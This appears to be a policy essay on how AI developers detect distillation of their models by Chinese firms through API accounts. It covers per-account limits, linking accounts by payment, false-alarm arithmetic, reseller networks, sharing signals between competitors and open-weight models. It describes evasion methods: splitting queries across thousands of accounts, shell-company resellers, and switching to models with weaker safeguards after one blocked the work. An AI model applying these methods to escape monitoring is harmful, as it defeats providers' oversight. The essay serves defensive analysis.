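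The advisory is more specific than earlier government statements, but some of its details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had been available since January of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. Mistakes like this don't refute the main accusation, which has other support, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists of models.

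A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July talks with American officials, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. They are right, and the American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself, but this doesn't answer the complaint about false identities and broken terms of service.

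### Why a limit per account fails

Suppose a company called Quartz wants 3 million answers in 30 days from a developer with 5 million customers. The developer limits each account to 500 queries a day. Quartz opens 2,000 accounts at $20 each, for a total cost of $40,000, and sends 50 queries a day from each one. It gets all 3 million answers while using only a tenth of each account's daily limit.

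The developer could lower the limit to 40. If 4 percent of its customers regularly send more than that, the change would interrupt the work of 200,000 people, while Quartz would need only 500 more accounts.

A better approach is to find the accounts run by the same customer and add up their usage, much as banks have to combine one customer's cash deposits. The developer can compare who pays for the accounts, which networks they connect from and how they are used. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If three payment sources each covered 400 of Quartz's accounts, each group would show 600,000 exchanges in a month, a large volume for a customer who has never contacted the sales department.

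A large total doesn't prove distillation, since a software company with 400 programmers might send as many queries. The developer can next check whether the queries are unusually systematic. A normal company asks about its own customers, code and day-to-day problems, while somebody building training data tends to ask thousands of variations on the same task and to concentrate on what the model does best. Software can measure this repetition, and an employee can then read a sample of the exchanges. If they don't look like ordinary work, the developer can ask the customer for an explanation, or slow or close the accounts.

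It usually makes sense to find the whole group of accounts before closing any of them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one at a time. The drawback of waiting is that the customer keeps collecting answers during the investigation.

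### How false alarms swamp reviewers

Quartz holds 2,000 of the developer's 5 million accounts, or 0.04 percent. Suppose the developer's software examines accounts individually and flags 90 percent of Quartz's accounts but only 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 1,800 accounts correctly and about 50,000 wrongly, so 96 or 97 of every 100 flagged accounts would be honest.

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each account, the work takes about 17,000 hours, or a month's work for about 115 full-time employees. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would still leave about 5,000 innocent customers on the list, nearly three times the number of guilty accounts. The two numbers would be equal at a rate of about 0.036 percent.

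Linking accounts before judging them greatly reduces the work. Suppose the developer finds 3,000 groups of at least 100 linked accounts, nearly all of them companies, universities and lawful resellers. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of these groups, reviewers would have about 30 honest groups to check along with Quartz's three. Two or three people could spend ten hours on each group and finish within a month.

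This method would miss the 800 Quartz accounts that don't share a payment source, unless their behavior identified them. Mistakes also become more serious because each one affects hundreds of people. If a university pays for 400 students from one account and a professor sets them all the same programming exercise, their queries could look very much like distillation. The developer should contact the university before closing the accounts.

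The three agencies also recommend slightly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers make worse training data. The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't know it. In the example, a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would mean altered answers for about 5,000 honest customers, some of whom might use them in their code. A customer whose account has been closed can at least complain. Altered answers seem defensible only after a person has reviewed the case, and not at all for medical or safety questions.

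### Resellers and secondhand transcripts

Many customers buy access through another company. An app may send its users' questions to several developers' models, and a cloud platform may offer the models to its own clients. Thousands of people can then look like one large customer to the developer. A reseller could help by attaching a permanent code to each user's queries, though this works only if the reseller is honest. The developer could then add up usage by code without learning anyone's name, and ask the reseller about any user whose total was unusually high.

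China also has a gray market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that provide access to American models in places the developers don't serve. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and served unrelated customers as well as distillers. Closing such a network also cuts off users such as a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay. This kind of use breaks the developer's terms but poses little threat to national security.

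Some resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Transcript buyers don't need an account, so a system that adds up purchases across accounts can't find them. Unlike smuggled chips, the same transcripts can be sold repeatedly. Developers can forbid resellers to keep or sell exchanges, and cut off those that do, but they can't recover copies that already exist.

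Anthropic also describes a reseller that MiniMax set up through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that its purpose was to collect exchanges. Checking the reseller's name would not have revealed the connection to MiniMax. Requiring large resellers to disclose their owners might have helped, though a front company could lie.

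### What developers see

A model developer can often learn more about a customer than a chip seller can, because people ask AI models about illnesses, lawsuits, marriages and unreleased products. According to the September report, Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded to Claude some requests from their own customers, who believed they were using a Chinese model. One request contained surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, China, and another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

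Those customers had good reason to object to what Moonshot and DeepSeek did. But the episode should also worry customers of American developers, because it shows that an investigator can read their exchanges and describe them in a public report, if only in general terms.

Developers can limit the intrusion by working in stages. Payment details, connection records and volumes are enough to link accounts and add up their use, and software can measure how repetitive the queries are without showing them to anyone. Employees then need to read only a sample of exchanges from the groups that the software flags. As with dummy servers, if a tenth of a group's accounts are distilling, a random sample of 22 accounts will usually include at least one of them, so the developer doesn't have to read exchanges from the several hundred others.

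Some business customers pay to have the developer not keep their queries. Reviewers then have little to read, so it makes sense to verify these customers' identity and ownership before they get access.

### Sharing signals between competitors

A distiller can divide its work among several developers, so that each sees only part of it in its own records. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, used another American developer's top model to solve cybersecurity problems and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so it switched to models whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. Strict monitoring at one company may therefore just send a distiller to a competitor.

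Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies' advisory recommends that the whole industry do this. Rivals may hesitate because customer lists are valuable and competition authorities may object if companies exchange commercial information. To avoid sharing full lists, developers could use the same secret formula to turn the payment details of banned accounts into scrambled codes, then compare only the codes. A match would show that two companies had dealt with the same payer without revealing the payer's name or what either company had sold.

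Sharing signals also spreads mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans a start-up and the others copy the ban, the start-up could lose access to every leading American model in a day. Companies should check their own evidence before acting on a competitor's warning, and give the customer someone to appeal to. This would slow their response slightly, which seems acceptable because most campaigns so far have lasted for weeks.

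### Models that anyone can download

None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer has no account, payment or record of queries to monitor, and can't withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Control 4E091 didn't cover these models either, and the EAR generally don't apply to software and technology that the public can freely obtain.

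Open weights also limit what monitoring can achieve for closed models. If a Chinese company distills a closed American model and publishes the new model's weights, others can use the copied capabilities without buying any queries. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Tracing the accounts used for distillation may help the developer stop later attempts, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights already downloaded.

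A company can also distill an open-weight model. The agencies' advisory lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025, so Moonshot could run it on its own chips and collect as many answers as it liked without OpenAI being able to count them.
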